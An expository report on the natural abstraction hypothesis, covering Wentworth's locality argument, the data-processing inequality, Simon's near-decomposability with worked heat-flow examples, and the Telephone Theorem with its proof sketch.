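# From local physical interaction to summaries shared by all observers: the core argument for natural abstractions

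## The argument in eight steps and the ideas it uses

A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that a wide range of observers would come to use because of how the world is built. Temperature is the standard example. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but physicists and cooks both summarize them with one number. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has argued since 2020 that everyday concepts such as "tree" and "pencil" mostly work the same way. His best-known argument for this, which this report calls the locality argument, starts from physics. Things directly affect only what is next to them, and noise destroys most of the detail as their effects spread, so distant observers all have the same few facts to work with.

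The argument addresses an old question about whether our large-scale concepts are features of the world or of us. Some clearly depend a lot on us. Orion, for example, looks like a hunter only from near the Sun, because its stars lie at distances that differ by hundreds of light years. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the philosopher W. V. Quine's general version of this worry, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while their inner parts have nothing in common. The paper then points to evidence that concepts do seem to converge. People can communicate through language, artificial neural networks seem to contain structure that people can interpret, and networks trained separately end up with similar internal representations.

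A toddler learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. By Wentworth's rough count in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, finding the right rule by elimination alone would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled pictures. So it seems that children must already have strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can name. But children share a brain design as well as a world, so this doesn't show which of the two those expectations come from. The locality argument is meant to show that the world would lead even observers with very different brains to the same concepts.

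### The eight steps

The argument needs two terms. The *microstate* of a system is its complete low-level state, such as the position and velocity of every molecule. A *summary* is a function of the microstate that keeps some of its information and drops the rest. The inference then runs:

1. Interaction is local: each part of the world directly affects only the parts next to it.
2. So influence between distant regions passes through a series of layers, each of which screens off the layers before it.
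3. Noise and chaos degrade what the layers carry.
4. Over many layers only conserved information survives, that is, information about the source that passes from one layer to the next without loss.
5. What survives is small compared with the system it came from.
6. What survives is the same whichever distant part of the world one reads it from.
7. Observers are distant from most of what they model, so this is the information they need.
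8. Hence different observers form the same summaries.

### The steps in a turning gear

A steel gear ten centimetres across and one centimetre thick turns on its axle about three times a second, so its rim moves at roughly one metre per second. The gear contains about 7 × 10²⁴ atoms. Writing down its microstate would take six numbers per atom, three for position and three for velocity.

An atom in one tooth of the gear pushes and pulls on the atoms around it but does not act directly on the opposite tooth (step 1). In the AXRP interview, Wentworth bases this premise on the speed of light, since a thing can interact directly only with what is nearby in space and time, and any other influence has to travel. A knock on one tooth therefore reaches the far side of the gear through the metal in between. That metal can be divided into nested shells around the tooth. Each shell "screens off" the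 shells inside it from everything outside it (step 2), meaning that if you had a complete record of what that shell did, knowing about the shells inside it would not improve your predictions of anything outside it.

Step 3 introduces heat. Every atom in the gear jitters and passes its jitter on to neighbours that are already jittering from other causes, so the effect of any one atom's motion soon can't be distinguished from the rest. Wentworth illustrates this with billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction. At one doubling per collision, an error of a nanometre grows to the width of a ball in about 26 collisions. Chaos of this kind can only amplify existing uncertainty, and Wentworth attributes the initial uncertainty to the limited precision of rulers and eyes.

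The gear's rotation is not lost this way. The metal is rigid, so no shell can turn faster than the next one for long without tearing loose, and each shell transmits the same rate of rotation to its neighbour (step 4). For someone interested in how the gear moves, some 4 × 10²⁵ numbers reduce to two, the gear's angle and its speed of rotation (step 5).

The first four steps don't imply that only a few quantities survive over distance. A world with purely local interactions could conserve a trillion separate quantities and carry all of them to distant places. In his slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth describes low-dimensional summaries as something that holds "empirically", and adds that this must hold fairly often for science to work as it does. Step 5 is therefore an observation about our universe, which is a different kind of claim from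 step 2.

The gear illustrates step 6. Its rotation speed can be estimated from a patch of metal by taking the average speed of the patch's atoms around the axle and dividing by the patch's distance from the axle. At room temperature an iron atom jitters at about 200 metres per second along any given direction, so a single atom is useless for measuring a rim speed of one metre per second. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of atoms. It is still about 20 metres per second for a patch of a hundred atoms, but only 0.2 millimetres per second for a trillion, which make up a speck about two thousandths of a millimetre wide. Any such speck on the gear away from the axle gives the same answer, but the jitter of one particular atom can't be read from any distant patch.

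The gear is an easy case because rigid metal ties all its parts to one rotation. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the harder case of a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out a television show and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Observers on different sides of the house receive different signals. Wentworth agreed that the surviving information can depend on the direction in which one draws the layers. So step 6 does not follow from the first five steps and needs separate support.

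A mechanic looks at the gear from a metre away, an engineer listens to the gearbox, and a designer wants to know how fast the gear will drive the next one. None of them can observe the motions of single atoms or would have any use for them, but all of them need to know the gear's rotation (step 7). So each forms a concept of how fast the gear is turning, though the mechanic gets it by eye and the engineer by ear (step 8).

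The last two steps go beyond physics. Step 7 moves from what reaches an observer to what the observer needs, and step 8 moves from what several observers need to what they will actually represent internally. When Wentworth was asked in 2022 which observers the claim covers, he answered that his mathematics did not address the question yet.

### The ideas from probability and information theory

The locality argument borrows its exact vocabulary from two branches of mathematics, and a coin is enough to introduce nearly all of it.

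A *probability distribution over microstates* gives each possible microstate a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. Suppose two atoms can each move left or right. If you know nothing else, each of the four microstates gets 1/4. Once you learn that the atoms move in the same direction, only two microstates remain, and each gets 1/2.

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a distribution, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Learning that the two atoms move together cuts the entropy of the pair from 2 bits to 1.

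*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average. It equals I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty in X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left in X once Y is known. If a clerk records a fair coin toss and gets it wrong one time in ten, the uncertainty about the toss falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits once the note is read, so the note carries about 0.53 bits about the toss.

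A *Markov chain* is a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Suppose a second clerk, as careless as the first, copies the first clerk's note without having seen the coin. The toss, the note and the copy then form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z. Someone who has the note cannot predict the copy any better by also learning the toss.

A *causal graph* extends this from a line to a network, with a dot for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For the clerks, the graph is the toss, the note and the copy in a row. For the gear, it has a dot for each patch of metal at each moment, with arrows into each dot from the same patch and its neighbours a moment earlier. Step 1 is the claim that this graph has no long arrows.

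A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. The first clerk's note is a blanket between the toss and the copy. In the gear, a closed shell of metal followed through time is a blanket between the inside and the outside. In step 2, a *layer* is one blanket in a nested series between a system and a distant place. The blankets determine what counts as "further away" but not how far, since we can space them closely or widely.

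A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of some data that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen quantity. If you toss a bent coin a thousand times to learn how biased it is, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. Storing the count takes about 10 bits, while the full record could take up to 1,000. Sufficiency depends on the question, so you would need the order to find out whether the coin wore down during the tosses.

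### Why information cannot grow along a chain

The theorem that supports steps 2 to 4 is the *data-processing inequality*. For any Markov chain X → Y → Z,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In a chain X → Y → Z, Z cannot carry more information about the source X than Y does, because Z depends on X only through Y.

The proof calculates in two ways how much Y and Z together reveal about X. Starting with Y, the total is I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which is zero in a Markov chain. Starting with Z, the total is I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, written I(X;Y|Z). The two totals must be equal, so I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

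In the clerk example, the first note carries 0.53 bits about the toss and the copy of it carries 0.32. The tenth clerk's note carries less than 0.01 bits, so reading it is barely better than guessing.

But the inequality allows information to pass along the chain without loss. This happens exactly when I(X;Y|Z) is zero, meaning that Z keeps all the information Y had about X. A row of perfect clerks would pass on the full bit forever. The loss in step 3 therefore has to come from physical noise in the layers. The inequality does imply that once a bit is lost, nothing further down the chain can restore it unless another path carries it around the gap, and a Markov blanket, by definition, leaves no other path.

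### How the argument developed

Wentworth first stated the idea in 2020, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The post proposes that to abstract is to keep the information that matters to things far away and discard the rest. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. An astronomer calculating the Sun's path can treat another star as a point mass. *Public Static*, from June 2020, adds the example of a New York street map, which omits potholes and building fronts but can still be used to answer questions about distance.

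Further posts on information at a distance followed. The 2021 Telephone Theorem, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line, turned step 4 into a mathematical statement about long chains of layers. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2023), described the Telephone Theorem as his main foundation for the past year and a half.

By the end of 2023 the emphasis had moved to a new object, the *natural latent*. This is a variable that each part of a system determines on its own, and that makes the parts independent once it is known. Both conditions can hold exactly or approximately. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of the pressure and temperature shared by two separate chunks of gas, and handles approximate cases, which the earlier results mostly did not. The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell uses natural latents to prove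 when one observer's variables must be a function of another's, which bears directly on step 8. It assumes that the two observers already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. The paper usually describes those parts as separated in space or time, but its proofs do not require this, so by 2025 the central theorem no longer used locality as a premise.

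## Herbert Simon's earlier argument from weakly coupled parts

Decades before Wentworth, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explained, without assuming anything about distance, how a few numbers can describe a complicated system. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) starts from the observation that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, which in turn consist of smaller subsystems. For example, cells make up tissues, and tissues make up organs. Simon calls any such arrangement a hierarchy, whether or not one part controls another.

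Parts of a hierarchy often interact much more within their own group than with parts of other groups. In a company, for example, two people in the same department usually deal with each other more than two people in different departments do. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the links between its groups are weak but still matter. He says that in the short run each group behaves almost independently of the others, and that in the long run the groups affect one another only through aggregates such as an average or a total.

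### Four cubicles in two rooms

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

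The smallest version has two rooms with two cubicles each. Call the temperatures a₁ and a₂ in room A, and b₁ and b₂ in room B. Heat flows between the cubicles of a room at rate 1 per degree of difference, and between facing cubicles of the two rooms at rate 0.01. For room A this gives

da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁)

da₂/dt = (a₁ − a₂) + 0.01(b₂ − a₂)

and room B has the same equations with the letters swapped.

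Adding the two equations and halving the result gives dA/dt = 0.01(B − A), where A is the room's average. The large terms cancel because heat moving between a₁ and a₂ does not change their average. Room B's average moves the opposite way at the same speed, so the gap between the rooms closes at rate 0.02. The gap takes 1/0.02 = 50 time units to shrink to about 37 percent of its starting size.

Subtracting the equations instead gives the difference within room A, which shrinks at a rate of about 2. The weak links change this rate by at most one percent. So differences within a room shrink to 37 percent of their initial size in about 0.5 time units, a hundred times faster than the difference between the rooms.

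With starting temperatures of 30, 20, 18 and 12 degrees, the equations give:

| Time | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 12.00 |
| 3 | 24.72 | 24.70 | 15.30 | 15.28 |
| 50 | 21.84 | 21.84 | 18.16 | 18.16 |
| 200 | 20.09 | 20.09 | 19.91 | 19.91 |

By time 3, room A's average has moved only 0.3 degrees from its starting value of 25, so ignoring room B would have caused only a small error. From then on, the two room averages are enough to predict all four temperatures to within about a hundredth of a degree. Any other start with averages of 25 and 15 and similar differences inside the rooms would lead to almost the same later temperatures.

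### What Simon and Ando proved

The general result comes from Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). They write the strengths of all the links as a matrix, with the members of each group next to one another. In a nearly decomposable system, the large entries then lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are close to zero. They show that one can treat such a system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. They wanted to justify economists' habit of studying one market while ignoring its weak links to the rest of the economy.

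*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) states the result for a matrix of probabilities. The matrix can describe a particle that wanders at random through the building, with each row giving its chances of moving from one cubicle to each of the others. Raising the matrix to the power k gives the chances after k steps. After fairly few steps, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so the particle's position in the room no longer depends on which cubicle it started in. Much later, all the rows of the matrix become identical, and the starting room no longer matters either.

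The averages in the four-cubicle building obey an exact equation of their own because each cubicle happens to have the same link to the other room. If the only link between the rooms were a wall between a₂ and b₁, those two cubicles would always be slightly closer to the final temperature than their neighbours, and an equation using only the averages would get the heat flow wrong by about half a percent. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, prove that nearly decomposable random processes in general come close to having an exact rule stated only in terms of their groups.

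Weak links between groups are not enough to guarantee a good approximation. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the error also depends on the inside of each group, including how strongly its parts are connected. If room A had a thick wall down its middle, its two halves could take as long to reach a common temperature as the two rooms do, and a single temperature would then describe room A badly.

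### The watchmakers

Simon admits that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, and the weaker the links between groups are required to be, the fewer systems qualify. But he finds such systems everywhere in nature and society. He explains this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus.

In Simon's parable, the watchmakers Tempus and Hora each make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. An unfinished assembly falls to pieces when its maker puts it down to answer the phone. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he loses all his work on the current watch whenever he takes a call. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he loses only the unfinished assembly when he takes a call.

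Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of a call each time either man adds a part. By Simon's figures, Tempus finishes 44 of every million watches he starts and loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each call. Hora finishes nine assemblies in ten and loses about five parts' worth at each call. Simon concludes that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, though he warns against taking the number seriously. His estimate is about double the correct ratio because he counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them run to all ten. By an exact count, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora adds about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000.

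In Simon's version for nature, parts drift into a small volume at a constant rate, with no watchmaker to assemble them. They may disperse before the next part arrives unless they have already formed something stable. Selection in this model means only that stable combinations last long enough to become parts of larger ones. Simon infers that among the possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve.

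The story assumes that stable combinations exist at every level between the parts and the whole. It also assumes that the parts arrive in the right order, and Simon thinks this second assumption makes the story understate the advantage of hierarchy. For comparison, he describes a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Opening it takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average by blind search, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. He leaves open whether the story or the safe is the better model of evolution.

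The watchmaker story explains why complex things have stable subunits, but stable subunits can still be strongly coupled. Hora's finished watch keeps time only because its units drive one another through rigid gears. Simon therefore needs a separate reason why the links between units should be weak, and he has a good one for chemistry. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and the atoms in a water molecule have used all of theirs, so the molecule can attract its neighbours only weakly. Typical covalent bonds within molecules have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can form between molecules. Weak links are harder to explain in organisms, because their parts have evolved together and natural selection can strengthen the links between two organs as well as weaken them.

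### Simon's doubt about what we can observe

Simon saw that his theory might seem to succeed because people overlook the systems that don't fit it. If some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, he wrote, "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding." Analysing one would mean tracking more interactions than a person could remember or calculate. He declined to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not. The watchmaker argument persuaded him that the first explanation was "at least half the truth".

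This is a problem for any claim that different observers will form the same concepts. Human scientists have similar limits of memory and attention. If these limits determine which systems they notice, their agreement is weak evidence about what an observer with a very different mind would find. That observer might have concepts for systems that people dismiss as noise.

The doubt is about how much of the world is like the building, but it does not affect the theorem. Once the links in the building are given, the two room averages predict its later temperatures for any observer, however much memory they have. Storing all four temperatures would add almost nothing after the first few time units. At least one exception is also visible, since Simon reports that consumption in an economy has strong links to most of the other sectors, and he has to modify the theory to account for it.

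### Later criticism and defence

Philosophers took up the idea through Wimsatt's *Complexity and Organization* (1972), and they have since argued about systems that seem impossible to decompose. According to Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf argued in 2018 that some network explanations are not causal, because they describe systems that cannot be decomposed. Weinberger replies that a system's variables can depend heavily on one another in the long run and still be nearly independent over shorter periods, so a critic who calls a system non-decomposable has to say over what period. Weinberger does not claim that this settles the dispute, and the reply can't help with a system whose parts all affect one another strongly at every time scale.

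In Weinberger's example, over a few years a wheat farmer can treat rainfall as affecting the harvest but not being affected by it. Over a century, farming changes the climate, so the influence runs both ways. Weinberger concludes that what counts as an independent subsystem, and hence as an outside cause, depends on the time scale.

This makes Simon's summaries less uniform across observers than they first appear. In the four-cubicle building, someone who acts within a tenth of a time unit needs all four temperatures, someone who plans ten units ahead needs only two averages, and someone who plans 500 units ahead needs only the average of the whole building. Their descriptions are compatible, since each shorter list can be calculated from the longer one by averaging. A fast observer could easily work out the slow observer's concept, but might have no reason to.

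In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward defend more broadly the view that such structure is really in the world. They list features that make causal reasoning possible, including that many variables are statistically independent and that the large-scale behaviour of many systems hardly depends on microscopic detail. They take the success of methods for discovering causes as evidence that the world has these features. They compare these methods to human vision, which interprets scenes as lit from above and is generally reliable because light usually does come from above. This gives Simon some support on the first half of his question, but it can't exclude the second half. The methods succeed on systems that have the required structure, so their success is little evidence of how many systems lack it.

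They also point out that evolution often explains why the parts of an organism are separable but can't explain separability in a fluid. Similarly, the watchmaker story applies only to things that form by assembly, so weakly coupled groups in anything else need a separate explanation. In the short essay *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* (Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, 2026), they add that causal concepts developed in this world may be poor guides in a world without these features.

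### How Simon's argument differs from the locality argument

Simon's theorem uses only the strengths of the links between parts, not their locations. He notes that in most physical and biological systems strong interaction goes with closeness, but that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and specific interaction over great distances. Two traders in London and Sydney who talk all day belong to one group in his sense, while neighbours who never speak do not. A telephone signal still passes through every metre of wire, so it doesn't violate locality, but such links make distance a poor guide to which parts form a group.

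His aggregates also have a different origin from the summaries in the locality argument. The room averages matter because they change slowly. The heat equations contain no noise, so in principle they destroy no information. At time 10 the original 10-degree difference in room A has shrunk to about 20 billionths of a degree, but a perfect thermometer could still detect it and a perfect calculator could work backwards to the starting temperatures. The information is lost only once noise hides such small differences.

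In the example of the randomly moving particle, the room is both the slow variable and the one about which information lasts longest. Suppose the particle is equally likely to start in any of the four cubicles and moves at the rates given above. Specifying its starting cubicle takes 2 bits. At time 3, its current position carries about 0.81 bits about where it started, nearly all of it about the room. By time 50, this has fallen to about 0.1 bits. But the room is not conserved information in the sense of step 4, because information about the starting room is eventually lost too.

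Of the eight steps, Simon's argument most strongly supports step 5, the claim that what survives is small. The locality argument takes this as an observation about our universe, while Simon derives it from weak coupling, since a hundred cubicles in ten rooms can soon be described by only ten numbers. His argument supports step 6 only within a group, because any thermometer in room A gives that room's average, but a thermometer in room B gives room B's. He also supports part of step 7, because if room B responds only to room A's average, predicting B requires only that average from A. His theory doesn't include the layers of step 2 or the noise of step 3, and he does not try to prove step 8.

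Neither premise implies the other. Simon's theorem would still hold in a world with action at a distance, where the members of each group were scattered across space and pulled on one another directly. Conversely, the atoms in a uniform crystal interact locally but don't form weakly coupled groups. Simon calls crystals and gases "flat" hierarchies because they consist of a huge number of similar units with no intermediate level. A thin gas splits into nearly independent molecules, but the molecules don't form larger groups.

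A row of a hundred identical cubicles, each exchanging heat with its neighbours at rate 1, has no weakly coupled parts, because the link across any division is as strong as the links on either side. The row's temperature patterns fade over times of about 1,010, 250, 113 and 63 units, continuing down to 0.25, without a hundredfold gap like the one between 50 and 0.5 in the two-room building. The slowest patterns are smooth waves along the whole row. They last because heat is conserved and has a long way to travel, and no division of the row into rooms would identify them.

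## The view that physics fixes the summaries: the Telephone Theorem

The slowest heat patterns in that row of cubicles last because heat can spread but can't disappear. The case for steps 2 to 4 in *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) relies on conservation more generally.

In the game of telephone, a player who can't tell whether she heard "dish" or "fish" has still learned a lot about the word. By the end of a long line the words are usually gone, but the last player may be able to guess how long the message was, because players pass on the length fairly reliably. Wentworth claims that slow, partial loss happens early in the line, and that far down it, players pass on whatever information is left almost perfectly and everything else is gone.

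### The theorem

M₀ denotes the source, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on denote the layers around it. In the gear, M₀ could be the motion of the atoms in one tooth, and Mₙ a complete record of the nth shell of metal around that tooth. Since each layer screens off the ones inside it, the layers form a Markov chain.

No path goes around a layer. If someone forgets a phone number and looks it up in a notebook a week later, the number was never lost from the chain, because the notebook was part of every layer in between.

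Someone who reads layer n can work out a probability for each possible state of the source. This set of probabilities, written P(M₀|Mₙ), is called the *posterior*. The Telephone Theorem states that the posterior converges as n grows, so in the limit, reading one layer or the next gives the same probabilities for the source. The layers may retain little information about the source, and if they lose all of it, the posterior converges to the probabilities one would assign without reading any layer.

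Wentworth states the theorem informally. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, state it precisely for chains whose variables either are discrete or have ordinary probability densities. In their version, the posterior converges in probability: the chance that it lies more than any given distance from its limit falls to zero. They also note that the posterior is a sufficient statistic of layer n for predicting the source.

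### Why distant layers have to agree

Let Iₙ stand for I(M₀;Mₙ), the number of bits that layer n carries about the source. By the data-processing inequality, Iₙ never increases from one layer to the next. It is also never negative, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit as n grows.

The losses must therefore shrink toward zero. If the first layer carries 100 bits about the source, at most 10,000 later steps can lose a hundredth of a bit or more, because that many losses would use up all 100 bits. The proof does not establish where in the chain those steps fall. This is one reason Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objects in *A rough and incomplete review* that the theorem covers only the infinite case.

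The last part of the proof gets from small losses to similar posteriors. The identity behind the data-processing inequality gives the loss between layer n and a layer k steps further out:

Iₙ − Iₙ₊ₖ = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ).

The right-hand side is what someone who already has the outer layer would gain by also reading the inner one. That person's beliefs would move from P(M₀|Mₙ₊ₖ) to P(M₀|Mₙ), since the outer layer adds nothing once the inner one is known. Call the new beliefs p and the old ones q. The gain is then the average, over everything the two layers might contain, of

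Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible states x of the source. This sum is the *relative entropy* of p and q. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and it can be small only if they are close. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality makes "close" exact. If the loss between two layers is a thousandth of a bit, the probabilities they give to any particular statement about the source differ by less than two percentage points on average.

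Far enough out, the total remaining loss is arbitrarily small, so the posterior at any late layer is close to the posterior at every later layer. This rules out a slow drift, in which neighbouring layers always nearly agree but the posterior never settles, and completes the proof.

The proof's only assumption about the world is that the layers form a Markov chain (step 2). It doesn't depend on distance or noise, so the theorem, like the data-processing inequality, also holds for a chain that loses no information.

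### When a step loses nothing

A companion result describes what perfect conservation looks like. The step from M₁ to M₂ loses no information about M₀ exactly when there are two functions f and g such that

f(M₁) = g(M₂)

with probability 1, and f(M₁) and g(M₂) each keep everything their own layer has to offer about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a *deterministic constraint*. In the party game, the length of the original message comes through perfectly only if each player's message is always exactly as long as the one before.

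The functions can differ from layer to layer. If one player whispers in English and the next translates into French without mistakes, the words change but the meaning can be computed from either message. Conserved information can also leave people uncertain about the source. A photocopy of the first careless clerk's note keeps all of the note's 0.53 bits about the coin toss, but its reader should be only 90 percent confident that the note is correct.

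Suppose first that the step from M₁ to M₂ loses no information about M₀. The average relative entropy between the two posteriors is then zero. Since relative entropy is never negative, it must be zero for every pair of messages m₁ and m₂ that can occur together, so P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂) for every such pair. Let f(m₁) be the posterior P(M₀|m₁) and g(m₂) the posterior P(M₀|m₂). Then f(M₁) always equals g(M₂), which is the constraint. f(M₁) also keeps all the information M₁ carries about M₀, because messages with the same value of f give the same posterior.

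For the other direction, suppose that such an f and g exist. Then f(M₁) and g(M₂) have the same value, so reading either one leads to the same beliefs about the source, with the same uncertainty. Since neither function discards information about the source, the two layers carry equal amounts of information about it. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* goes through both directions line by line for variables with finitely many values.

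Wentworth found the companion result first, as he recounts in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021). He had started from chaotic systems, where anything that isn't a conserved quantity eventually behaves as if it were random, and he wanted a version for systems with real randomness. A result about quantities that match exactly seemed useless, so he dropped it. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he noticed that mutual information has to level off as one moves outwards, and levelling off was the condition he had already analysed.

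### A message with one fragile bit

Suppose a two-bit message passes down a long line of players, and the original is equally likely to be any of the four possibilities. Each player copies the second bit perfectly but flips the first with probability 0.01. After n steps, the first bit is wrong with probability (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2, because an even number of flips cancels out.

| Steps | Chance that the first bit is wrong | Bits left about the first bit | Bits lost at the next step | Bits left in total |
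|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.081 | 2 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.060 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.56 | 0.027 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 43.4% | 0.013 | 0.0005 | 1.013 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.000 |

Someone who hears a 1 in the first position should be 91 percent confident after 10 steps that the original was a 1, but only 57 percent confident after 100. After 1,000 steps, the first bit carries practically no information about the original. Two neighbouring players at that point may hear different first bits, but their posteriors are practically identical, since both are sure of the second bit and give even odds on the first. The deterministic constraint between them is that their second bits match.

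Once little of the first bit is left, the remainder halves about every 17 steps. This is why Wentworth treats long-range information as nearly all-or-nothing. A flip rate of one in a hundred loses little information from one player to the next, but almost none is left after a few hundred players. A centimetre of steel is about 40 million atoms thick, so even short everyday distances have room for many layers.

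The flip rate was an assumption, and it can't be derived from the theorem. Whether most physical quantities resemble the first bit or the second is a question about physics. Chan and colleagues therefore list as a separate claim that locality, noise and chaos keep most information from ending up in many places at once.

### A toaster and a box of gas

Wentworth's first physical example is measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster's temperature is the original message, and successive layers of air pass it along. The air is cooler than the toaster, but if it always cools by a predictable amount, one can correct for the difference, just as one can translate the French message back into English. Unpredictable effects, such as small air currents, destroy information.

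In the toaster example, the total heat flow is a better candidate for the conserved quantity than the temperature at one point, because the theorem is about whole layers. Heat from the toaster spreads over a larger area as it travels, so its effect on any one patch of air weakens with distance, while the air currents don't weaken to match. Far enough away, a single thermometer will pick up only noise. But once the toaster has been on for long enough, and if nothing else in the room gives off or absorbs heat, the same amount of heat per second passes on average through every closed surface around it.

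In the second example, each layer is a snapshot of every molecule in a sealed box of gas at one moment. The molecules collide chaotically, and Wentworth argues that the collisions quickly magnify quantum uncertainty until the early details are useless for prediction. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do carry over, because the physics holds them fixed. Each has the same value whichever snapshot it is calculated from, so each gives a deterministic constraint. Wentworth says that if physicists found another such quantity, we might want to add it to the list.

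He says that temperature, density and pressure would do equally well, which is nearly right. In a thin gas the pressure follows from the other two, so these three quantities don't reveal how much gas there is. A litre of air and ten litres of the same air have the same values for all three. The volume must be added to recover the original list. The energy stays fixed only while the box is insulated.

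In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explains how chaos removes the rest. Over time, the visible state of a chaotic system comes to depend on finer and finer details of its starting state. A simple example is a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, where each step deletes the first digit and moves the others up one place. After 100 steps, the first ten digits are the ones that began in places 101 to 110. Someone who measured the starting state to 50 binary digits, about one part in 10¹⁵, can't predict any of them.

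*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* adds a counting argument. Take a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, and suppose you know all but 50 of the inputs. For nearly every such function, your best prediction of the output is still almost exactly 50/50. The 50 unknown bits leave about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and if the function assigns outputs to them at random, the share of ones will differ from a half by only about one part in a hundred million. The argument then treats the long-run behaviour of colliding balls as similar to a typical function of their starting positions. This is an analogy, since the laws of motion are not a random function and total energy does stay predictable. Still, it makes step 3 easier to believe by suggesting that losing predictive information is normal and that keeping it needs a special reason.

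Both arguments are about someone who doesn't know the starting state exactly. If the laws are deterministic and reversible, a complete snapshot preserves all information about the starting state, so the whole microstate counts as conserved.

The gas example also connects the theorem to established physics. Josiah Willard Gibbs's statistical mechanics describes a gas in equilibrium by a probability distribution over microstates, called an ensemble, which depends only on conserved quantities. In the simplest ensemble, every microstate with the given energy, volume and number of molecules is equally likely. Wentworth takes the success of this method as evidence for his approach. As he points out in his project update, physicists use it for information that travels forward in time, towards equilibrium. The Telephone Theorem applies to layers drawn in any direction, including outwards through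 space. The success of Gibbs's method is good evidence about gases left alone for a long time, but much weaker evidence about information that has crossed a forest or a city, where little is in equilibrium.

### The big loophole

The Telephone Theorem guarantees agreement between layers only in the limit, so no two layers ever have to match exactly. Wentworth calls this "the big loophole", and it matters mostly when a system copies information many times.

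In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original piece, then throws the original away. Each new piece's length is slightly off by a random amount, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent. The person then repeats the process with each new piece. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, which together make up layer n.

No layer fixes the next one, because every cut adds fresh error. Any single piece also gets worse without limit. Its errors add up along its line of descent, so after n rounds it is typically off by σ√n. The average length of all the pieces does much better. The first round adds an error with variance σ²/2 to the average, the second adds σ²/4, the third σ²/8, and so on. After n rounds the variance is

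σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which approaches σ² and never exceeds it. However many rounds go by, the pieces together are as good as one measurement of the original string with an error of σ.

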